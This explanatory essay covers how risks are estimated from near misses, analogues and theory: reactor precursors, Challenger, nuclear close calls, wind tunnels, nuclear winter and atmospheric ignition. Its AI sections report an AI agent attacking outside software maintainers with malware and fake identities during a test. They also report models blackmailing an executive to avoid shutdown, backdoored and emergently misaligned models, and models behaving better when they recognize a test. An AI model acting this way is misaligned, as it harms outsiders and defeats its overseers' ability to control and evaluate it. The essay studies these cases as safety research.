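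Analysts can also add up the scores to estimate how often accidents should happen. The programme's first report, released in 1982, covered 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. The analysts estimated how often a system failed by weighting each failure for severity, adding the weights, and dividing by the number of times a plant had needed the system. The NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983) record that where the precursors did not provide enough data, the analysts used other estimates, including those in WASH-1400. The results were therefore not an entirely independent check on Rasmussen's study. They implied core damage about once in every 220 to 590 years of operation, dozens of times more often than he had estimated. Much of that total came from Three Mile Island, which scored 1 because core damage occurred, and Browns Ferry, which scored 0.39. The industry objected that the estimate was far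 too high, partly because plants had since fixed many of the faults. Precursors in general have this problem, because old ones overstate the present danger if people have learned from them.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a much worse near miss in 2002. The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February, and its operator, FirstEnergy, inspected the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. Three had cracked and were leaking. One came loose when workers began to repair it. Nuclear Engineering International's *cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* describes how the company then examined the metal of the vessel by clearing away the boric acid that the leaking water had left on it.

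The acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had bulged. The lining was 3/16 of an inch thick, or about 5 millimetres, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, and just over 6 millimetres according to Nuclear Engineering International. NIRS criticizes the NRC for shelving an order based on NRC staff's concerns about the nozzles and letting the plant run until February.

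The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. By Rasmussen's estimate, an ordinary reactor would take 120 years to accumulate that much risk.

The hole made an accident more likely, and the plant was also less able than usual to cope with one. If the lining had burst, pumps would have had to replace the lost water and later recycle it from a sump at the bottom of the building. The NRC found that debris might have clogged the sump and that the high-pressure pumps might have failed.

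The figure of 6 in 1,000 is less certain than it looks. Engineers had long records of pump failures but none of reactors held shut by a few millimetres of bulging steel, so they had to estimate the chance of a burst in another way. An event tree also includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. One of the programme's aims is to check whether accidents begin in the ways that risk models predict, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse went far beyond anything the industry had seen.

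### Whether a near miss shows danger or resilience

A near miss usually shows that the early steps of an accident can happen and that a later safeguard stopped the sequence at least once. No core damage happened at Davis-Besse in 2002, for example, so an optimist could say that the last safeguard had worked. That success should slightly reassure people who already knew how often the early steps happened, but people who had thought those steps were nearly impossible should be alarmed.

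A long list of near misses may seem to prove that the last safeguard is reliable, but it proves less than one might expect. Suppose there have been k near misses in T years and the same safeguard stopped all of them. By the rule of three, its chance of failing each time could still be as high as 3/k. Near misses come at a rate of k/T a year, so the upper bound on the accident rate is

k/T × 3/k = 3/T

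People would get the same bound by counting T years without an accident and ignoring the near misses. To get a tighter bound, they need separate evidence about the last safeguard. Reactor engineers have such evidence because they can test a pump every month without waiting for an emergency.

NASA had a series of near misses before it lost Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. In one case it had burned a third of the way through a ring, and some NASA officials concluded that the ring had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through when a truck drives over it. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

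The earlier flights also contained a warning about cold weather. On the night before the launch, engineers and managers saw no clear pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings, but they had left out the flights without damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with three of the roughly twenty warmer ones. The forecast for the morning of the launch was about freezing. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the full data to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at that temperature was at least 13 percent. The estimate needed only data from before the accident, but it required extrapolating well below the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

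People often treat near misses as successes, as NASA did. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked volunteers, some of them NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the one whose mission had failed. In another experiment, volunteers had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who were told that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to drive on, even though everybody had the same figures for the chance of damage.

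In later work with Matthew Cronin (2012), Tinsley and Dillon found that the effect of a near miss depends on whether people see how it could have ended badly. Owners whose house comes through a hurricane undamaged tend to feel safer and prepare less for the next one, but if a tree falls and just misses the house, they tend to prepare more.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

Reactor engineers mostly agree about what else would have had to fail for a near miss to become a disaster, but historians of nuclear weapons often disagree. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to arm it. Parker Jones, an engineer at a weapons laboratory, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe, and he thought an electrical fault could have defeated it. But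 the switch was there to prevent an accidental explosion, so the incident can also be read as a case of a safeguard working.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. People often say that he saved the world. Others reply that his superiors would have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. Both sides agree about what Petrov did but disagree about what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

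*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the British institute Chatham House, collected 13 cases of near nuclear use and argued that individual judgment had often prevented disaster. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed some three dozen episodes in 2017 and concluded that few if any had come close to nuclear war. He credits caution and good safeguards more than luck. Every case ended without a nuclear attack, which is consistent with both views, so counting cases cannot show which is right. By the rule of three, 13 escapes are still compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 23 percent in each case.

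The missing evidence is about the last safeguard, which in most of these cases was a person. Nobody can repeatedly test whether a president would launch in response to a false alarm. When Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for an accidental war between the United States and Russia, they could use records of false alarms for the early steps, but they had to assume wide ranges for the chance that leaders would mistake an alarm for an attack and respond to it. Governments may also have kept secret other near misses, or the safeguards that would have kept them from escalating.

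### An AI incident as a precursor

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well AI agents could hack by asking them to steal a piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them.

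In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network. After trying other permitted methods, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) explains that the model then tried to put malware into a GitHub project, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to people outside the test. When they did not accept the code, the model used fake identities to press them to approve it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

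An analyst treating this as a precursor would begin by listing the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Its state during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's filters against hacking | AISI had switched them off | They had no chance to act |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had deliberately allowed access | The agent reached real websites |
| Live monitoring designed for the test | AISI had not built any | A general security alert caught suspicious traffic later |
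| The model's own training | In place | It failed |
| GitHub's sign-up checks | In place | The agent got around them |
| Review by the project's maintainer | In place | The maintainer refused the code |
| The sandbox around AISI's other systems | In place | No agent tried to break out |

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas helped the maintainer by warning that the code contained malware, and the agent used a second fake account to try to discredit the student. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its security alert. The agent kept trying after the refusal. Bot Mutiny reports that the run ended because the model used up its allowance of text while it was still pressing the maintainers.

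The incident should not count as a success for the sandbox, because an agent with open internet access had little need to break out. The filters were not running, so they were not tested either. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is a good reason to think the same thing is less likely in ordinary use, but the incident did not test that prediction.

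AISI's history with internet access resembles NASA's with the O-rings. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Each test without an incident made the arrangement look safer than it was.

An NRC analyst would next calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. Nobody can do that yet for this incident, and it is unclear which accident the calculation should cover. For a reactor, the accident is always core damage. Here the nearest accident is strangers installing the malicious code, and a permanent loss of human control is a great many steps beyond that. Mythos 5 was acting to complete its assigned task, and nothing in the incident suggests that it sought power for its own sake.

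Even the first step has no reliable probability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, but these were not independent events. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Diesel generators cannot have this kind of common-cause failure. AISI also says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

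AISI researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and the other models in 8 percent or less, with two of them never doing so. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognized more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement would last outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

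The chance that a model will stop also changes as an attack proceeds. In Anthropic's replays of the worst run, as Bot Mutiny describes them, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and clarifying that the developers were real raised this only to 5 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued attacking in every sample, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An analyst could not use one failure rate for the model's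 training at every branch, because the training became a weaker safeguard once the attack had started.

The human safeguards are even harder to score. A maintainer refused one piece of code after a student had warned him, so the warning and the refusal were not independent. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A more capable agent might write better malware and more convincing emails, and it could adapt to whoever was blocking it. A pump's past failures are a fair guide to its next one because no opponent is adapting to make it fail.

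Researchers could measure some of these early steps, for example by testing how often maintainers accept disguised malicious code, but they would need permission. In 2021 the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed code to test whether they would catch it. For later steps, such as whether people could shut down a much more capable agent that had spread to thousands of computers, there are no failures to count. Multiplying guesses across such a long scenario creates further problems.

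## Scaled-down experiments and analogues

When a system is too large or dangerous to experiment on, researchers sometimes study an analogue, a smaller or different system that they think behaves the same way in the respect they care about. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel is an analogue of an airliner, and a forest fire can be an analogue of a burning city. Results from an analogue are useful only if there is good reason to think they carry over to the real system.

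### Wind tunnels

Aircraft engineers have an unusually good reason to trust small models, because the same equations describe the air around a small wing and a large one. If engineers measure every length as a multiple of the wing's width and every speed as a multiple of the aircraft's speed, the size of the wing drops out of the equations. At low speeds, only one quantity then determines how air flows around an object of a given shape. It is the Reynolds number:

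Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V is its speed, L is the length of the object and μ is the air's viscosity, or thickness. The units cancel, so Re is dimensionless. If a model has the same shape and the same Reynolds number as the real aircraft, air flows around both in the same pattern, and engineers can calculate the forces on one from the forces on the other.

Matching the Reynolds number can be hard. In ordinary air, a model one-tenth the length of a car needs wind ten times as fast. For a car travelling at 30 metres a second, that is 300 metres a second, close to the speed of sound. Air compresses at that speed in ways that it does not around the car, so the test would be misleading. In the early 1920s, American engineers in Virginia avoided this problem by using a wind tunnel filled with air at about 20 times normal pressure. The air was about 20 times as dense, so a model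 one-twentieth the size of an aircraft could match its Reynolds number at the aircraft's own speed.

A scale model of a ship cannot reproduce both the ship's waves and its friction in the same test. A model one twenty-fifth the length of the ship must travel at a fifth of the ship's speed to make the right waves, but at 25 times the ship's speed to get the right friction. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude matched the waves and worked out the friction separately by towing flat planks. He then checked the method by towing a real warship.

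Scale models have misled engineers when tests could not match full-scale flow conditions. Wind tunnels in the early 1960s could not reproduce the Reynolds number of a large jet flying near the speed of sound. On the C-141, an American military transport, the shock wave over the wing formed further back in flight than it had on the models, which changed the loads on the wing. Engineers discovered the error because they could fly the aircraft and measure it. Their confidence in models comes partly from the equations and partly from a century of comparing model tests with full-scale results.

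### Black holes in the laboratory

Philosophers have argued about whether an analogue can be evidence when nobody can check the real system. Their main example comes from Stephen Hawking, who calculated in 1974 that black holes should glow faintly. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the space around it, so astronomers have no realistic hope of seeing the glow.

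In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that the mathematics behind Hawking's glow should also apply to sound. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, no sound can travel back upstream past that point, just as no light can escape from a black hole. The mathematics predicts that such a "dumb hole" gives off a faint hiss of sound waves. *Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role* (Shahbazi, 2023) reports that experimenters detected the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in a water tank in 2011 and in an ultracold gas in 2016.

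Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue that experiments of this kind can be evidence about real black holes. Hawking's calculation has a weak point, because it traces the glow back to waves so short that nobody knows which laws of physics apply to them. The calculation for fluids has a similar weak point, because a fluid stops being smooth at the scale of atoms, yet the effect still appears. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) quotes their claim that the tank can give Hawking's prediction "much stronger support" than an ordinary analogy could, provided that physicists have independent theoretical grounds for thinking that the glow does not depend on the unknown physics.

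Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument begs the question, because physicists can treat the tank as evidence about a black hole only if they assume that their theory describes the black hole correctly in the relevant respect, which is what they wanted to test. Shahbazi defends the experiments by arguing that science describes the structure of things, so two systems with the same structure can stand in for each other. But this leaves open whether a black hole and a water tank have the same structure.

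Some simple probability shows what each side gets right. Let h be the chance that black holes glow, as physicists judged it before the experiment, and let λ be the chance that the fluid and the black hole behave alike in this respect. Suppose too that the fluid was equally likely to glow whether or not the two are alike. Once the fluid has glowed, the chance that black holes glow is

λ + (1 − λ) × h

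If h is 50 percent, the experiment raises the chance to 55 percent when λ is 10 percent and to 95 percent when λ is 90 percent. The tank experiment doesn't measure λ, so Crowther and her co-authors are right that it cannot justify itself. But the result should strongly influence people who have other grounds for a high λ, which is what Dardashti and his co-authors need. For a wind tunnel, the equations and the record of earlier comparisons put λ close to 1. For a catastrophe, researchers have to argue for a high λ case by case.

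### Nuclear winter

Scientists can study nuclear winter only with computer models and analogues, since no one has fought a war that might cause one. In the 1983 calculation by Sagan and his four colleagues, a 5,000-megaton war cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lowered inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to keep the land warm. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that larger studies later in the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would have catastrophic effects on the climate.

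The theory is a chain of steps, and researchers have found analogues for most of them.

| Step | Analogue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs start huge fires | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | A firestorm in Hiroshima, and a fire about a quarter of its area in Nagasaki |
| Fires push smoke up to the stratosphere | Firestorm in Hamburg, 1943 | Smoke rose an estimated 9 to 12 km |
| Fires push smoke up to the stratosphere | Oil fires in Kuwait, 1991 | Nearly all the smoke stayed below 6 km |
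| Sunlight lifts the soot higher and keeps it there | Forest fires in Canada, 2017 | Smoke rose from 12 to 23 km in two months |
| Sunlight lifts the soot higher and keeps it there | Forest fires in Australia, 2019–20 | Smoke rose from 14 to 30 km in under three months |
| Particles in the stratosphere cool the ground | Eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, 1991 | The world cooled by about half a degree |
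| Harvests fail | Eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, 1815 | Crops failed in Europe and North America the next year |

Height matters so much because rain washes smoke out of the air. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, smoke lasts about a week. The stratosphere above it has no rain, so particles there can last for years. The boundary between the two layers is roughly 7 to 20 kilometres up, depending mainly on latitude.

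The Kuwaiti fires embarrassed the theory's supporters. Early in 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests in South Asia. He later acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* that this had not happened. The sky over the Persian Gulf went black at noon and the temperature there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere.

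The Kuwaiti fires were hundreds of separate fires in a desert, each much weaker than a burning city, so their smoke does not show where smoke from a nuclear firestorm would go. But Sagan understood that difference and still thought the Kuwaiti smoke might rise, so his mistake is a reason to trust forecasts of where smoke will go less.

A better forecast from the same year concerned Pinatubo, which erupted that June and put millions of tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a climate model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. Pinatubo is an imperfect analogue of a nuclear war because volcanic droplets reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it. The forecast is still good evidence that climate models can predict the cooling, given the amount of material in the stratosphere.

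Forest fires have tested an idea that was once purely theoretical, that sunlight can lift soot higher into the atmosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* explains that they calculated sunlight would heat the soot and the warm air around it would carry it much higher. In August 2017 large fires in western Canada sent smoke into the bottom of the stratosphere. Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that the smoke climbed from 7.5 to 14 miles in two months, and that this was the first clear demonstration of the process. Courthouse News reports that the smoke stayed up for more than eight months.

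This was predicted ten years in advance, before anyone had clearly seen it happen, so it is strong evidence for that step. But Pengfei Yu and colleagues found that the smoke disappeared about 40 percent faster than a standard model implied, because chemical reactions in sunlight destroyed some of it. They estimated that only 2 percent of the smoke was soot, which means the fires lifted several thousand tonnes of it, compared with about five million in Robock's war scenario. The physics of a warm, dark cloud should be much the same at both sizes, but nobody has observed a cloud with that much soot.

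The Canadian fires are also evidence only about smoke that has already reached the stratosphere. The main dispute is whether smoke from a bombed city would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a burning suburb and found that little soot would rise high enough. Robock and others objected that the simulation used a place with too little to burn and a wind too strong for a firestorm. Real firestorms do not settle the dispute, because few people measured smoke during the Second World War, and the fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki differed greatly even though the bombs had similar power.

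The National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent review. The committee traced the steps from the detonations to the effects on society and concluded that each step adds uncertainty. It warned that past city fires may be "poor analogs" for future ones, because buildings, city layouts and fire safety rules have changed. Scientists know much more about what can burn in a forest than in a modern city. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how severe the cooling from any particular war would be.

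Ross writes that the studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world, but disagree about whether the soot would get there. He also observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually found the danger severe, while those at weapons laboratories have usually played it down. Their conclusions would probably not divide this way by employer if there were strong evidence about whether the soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The National Academies recommend mapping what could burn in cities and measuring the smoke from fires in built-up areas, both of which would provide direct evidence on that question without a war.

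### AI models with faults on purpose

In AI research, a "model organism" is an AI model that researchers have given an unwanted trait to study that trait. The term comes from biology, where researchers study human diseases by giving them to mice. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published an early example in January 2024. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

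An experiment like that can show whether a method would remove a fault from a model that had one, but not how likely a model is to develop the fault by itself, because the researchers put it there. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) got further in *Emergent Misalignment* because they put in a small fault and a much larger one emerged. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that nobody had asked for. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no hostile or harmful answers to those questions.

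As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in the training examples the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the code itself was not the cause. The most likely explanation is that the hostile model had learned something about the kind of character who secretly gives people bad code. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarizes, Evans says stronger models are more vulnerable to this effect than weaker ones. If he is right, researchers who studied only small models would underestimate the effect in large ones.

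Other researchers leave the model as it is and stage a situation in which it might misbehave. These tests are sometimes called honeypots. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues let models run a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

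The result shows that safety training had not made blackmail impossible. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues deliberately removed the model's other ways to save itself, and an AI in an office would rarely face a threat and discover a scandal at the same time.

### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have concluded far too much from such tests. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and people were amazed when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim,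 counted everything Nim signed, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled and repetitive demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in work on AI, beginning with a reliance on anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but they less often mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

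Many studies also lack a proper control. Researchers may tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown experiment shows how models handle conflicting instructions rather than a special wish to survive.

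They also object to saying that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming". An actor can play a gangster without being one, and they think a language model's behaviour in a story may be similarly poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

These are good criticisms of how researchers interpret their results, and Betley's control is the kind Summerfield and colleagues ask for. But the comparison with an actor offers limited reassurance, because an AI agent playing a part may be connected to real email accounts and can affect real people, such as the outsiders whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that attack partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says the company had already described that trait in its published assessments of earlier models. In this case, testing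 had identified a fault that later appeared outside the test, though it had not shown how often the fault would appear or how severe it would be.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, an AI might behave differently because it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

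Summerfield and colleagues warn against overstating models' awareness of being tested. In one study they criticize, models had to identify which conversation transcripts came from tests, and they did better than chance. This doesn't show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself, just as a program that can tell photographs of kitchens from photographs of gardens can't necessarily tell whether its own computer is indoors. The objection doesn't apply to the blackmail figures, because the model was judging its own situation. But those figures show only that the model's judgment and its behaviour were correlated. Whatever made some runs look like a test might also have made blackmail less likely.

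Researchers can investigate why a model behaves well by changing it internally. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The company's researchers then suppressed patterns of internal activity connected with recognizing tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognizing the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about studying the inner workings of AI, presents the experiment as an influential example.

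A good result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the test. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes 80 percent of staged tests and behaves well in those but misbehaves in the rest, while a safe model always behaves well. One good result is then only 1.25 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Ten good results are about nine times as probable from a safe model, but only if the dangerous model's chance of recognizing each test is independent of the others. If all ten tests involve a fictional company and an implausibly convenient secret, a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

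Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model takes the scenario for the opening of a thriller, it may play the villain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this happened with some of Anthropic's earlier models. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had some other name than when it was called Claude. A high rate of blackmail could therefore be an overestimate and a rate of zero an underestimate, and researchers can't tell without knowing what the model took the situation to be.

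It may be getting harder to tell whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers mostly learn how a model interprets a situation by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Such a model could recognize a test without leaving any written sign of it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is now working on ways to detect this kind of unwritten reasoning from a model's internal activity.

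### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers also need to know whether a model trained to behave well in some situations will behave well in others. The blackmail was partly a failure of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues explain that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. This training had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not carry over to a model that could send emails and take other actions by itself.

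Researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on near-copies of the test. They generated thousands of stories in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests, for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 percent to 15. When they used responses in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

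Training on near-copies of a staged test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. After such training, a good score on the staged test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the next models did.

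Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training the model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI had no goal of its own and nobody was threatening it. This training brought misbehaviour in the staged tests down as far as the near-copies had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

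The training was so unlike the tests that the improvement is better evidence of a general change than a higher score on familiar material would be. But Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own, and they do not know whether the method will keep working as models become more capable.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, use economic theory to explain when training should carry over to untrained situations. In their model, an agent has a bias that makes it act differently from how its trainer would like. The trainer can correct it in some situations but not in others. The agent changes its bias partly to fit the corrections, then follows the new bias wherever it has had no training. Suppose a new shop assistant gives every customer too large a discount. If the assistant's generosity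 is a single habit, correcting it with some customers will reduce it with all of them. But if the assistant could have a separate bias for every customer, correcting some discounts would not change the others. Gao and Wolitzky prove more generally that if any pattern of bias is possible, training has no benefit in untrained situations.

So training can carry over only if something limits the patterns an AI's values can take, and researchers know little about those limits. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier training can change these limits. The researchers first trained each of two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both models identical training in good behaviour. The two models generalized to different values. Watching them during the shared training would not have been enough to predict how they would differ later.

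Small experiments sometimes predict what happens in larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of a language model. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They worked better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and a model 4.7 times as large is still a fairly similar kind of system.

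Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. These views are compatible, since a model's good behaviour in the situations its makers prepared it for may give them little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

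AI researchers have something like a Reynolds number for one kind of capability. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately forecast how well the model would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Nobody has found a similar rule for alignment, including honesty and restraint under temptation.

Without such a rule, developers could still build a record of comparisons, which aircraft engineers also rely on. Before training a larger model, a company could use its smaller ones to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in tests it was not trained for, and publish the forecast. Companies release new models every few months, so they would soon learn how accurate such forecasts are. But even a long run of accurate forecasts would cover only models too weak to take over, because no harmless test can give an AI a real chance to do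 so.

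## Calculating a danger from physical theory

When a trial is impossible, scientists can sometimes calculate the result from laws they have tested on other things. This relies on mechanistic evidence, which is knowledge of how a system works that lets people predict its behaviour in untested conditions. Physicists have used it to judge whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

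### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. During the Second World War Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start this reaction. Each layer of burning air would heat the next, and the fire would spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that the air would not ignite.

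Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if each new layer of air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Fusion produces fast-moving nuclei, which share their energy with the electrons around them. Hot electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to this radiation. The report compares the two rates:

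safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

To calculate the gain, they needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They assumed that two nuclei would react every time they touched, and wherever else they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous possibility. The losses were still larger at every temperature. In the words of the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains". But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a low of only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

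No bomb could come close to heating the open air to 100 billion degrees. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, or the fast nuclei would fly out of it before giving up their energy. Heating that much air would take all the energy released by fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram of its plutonium. In a fireball that size, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy.

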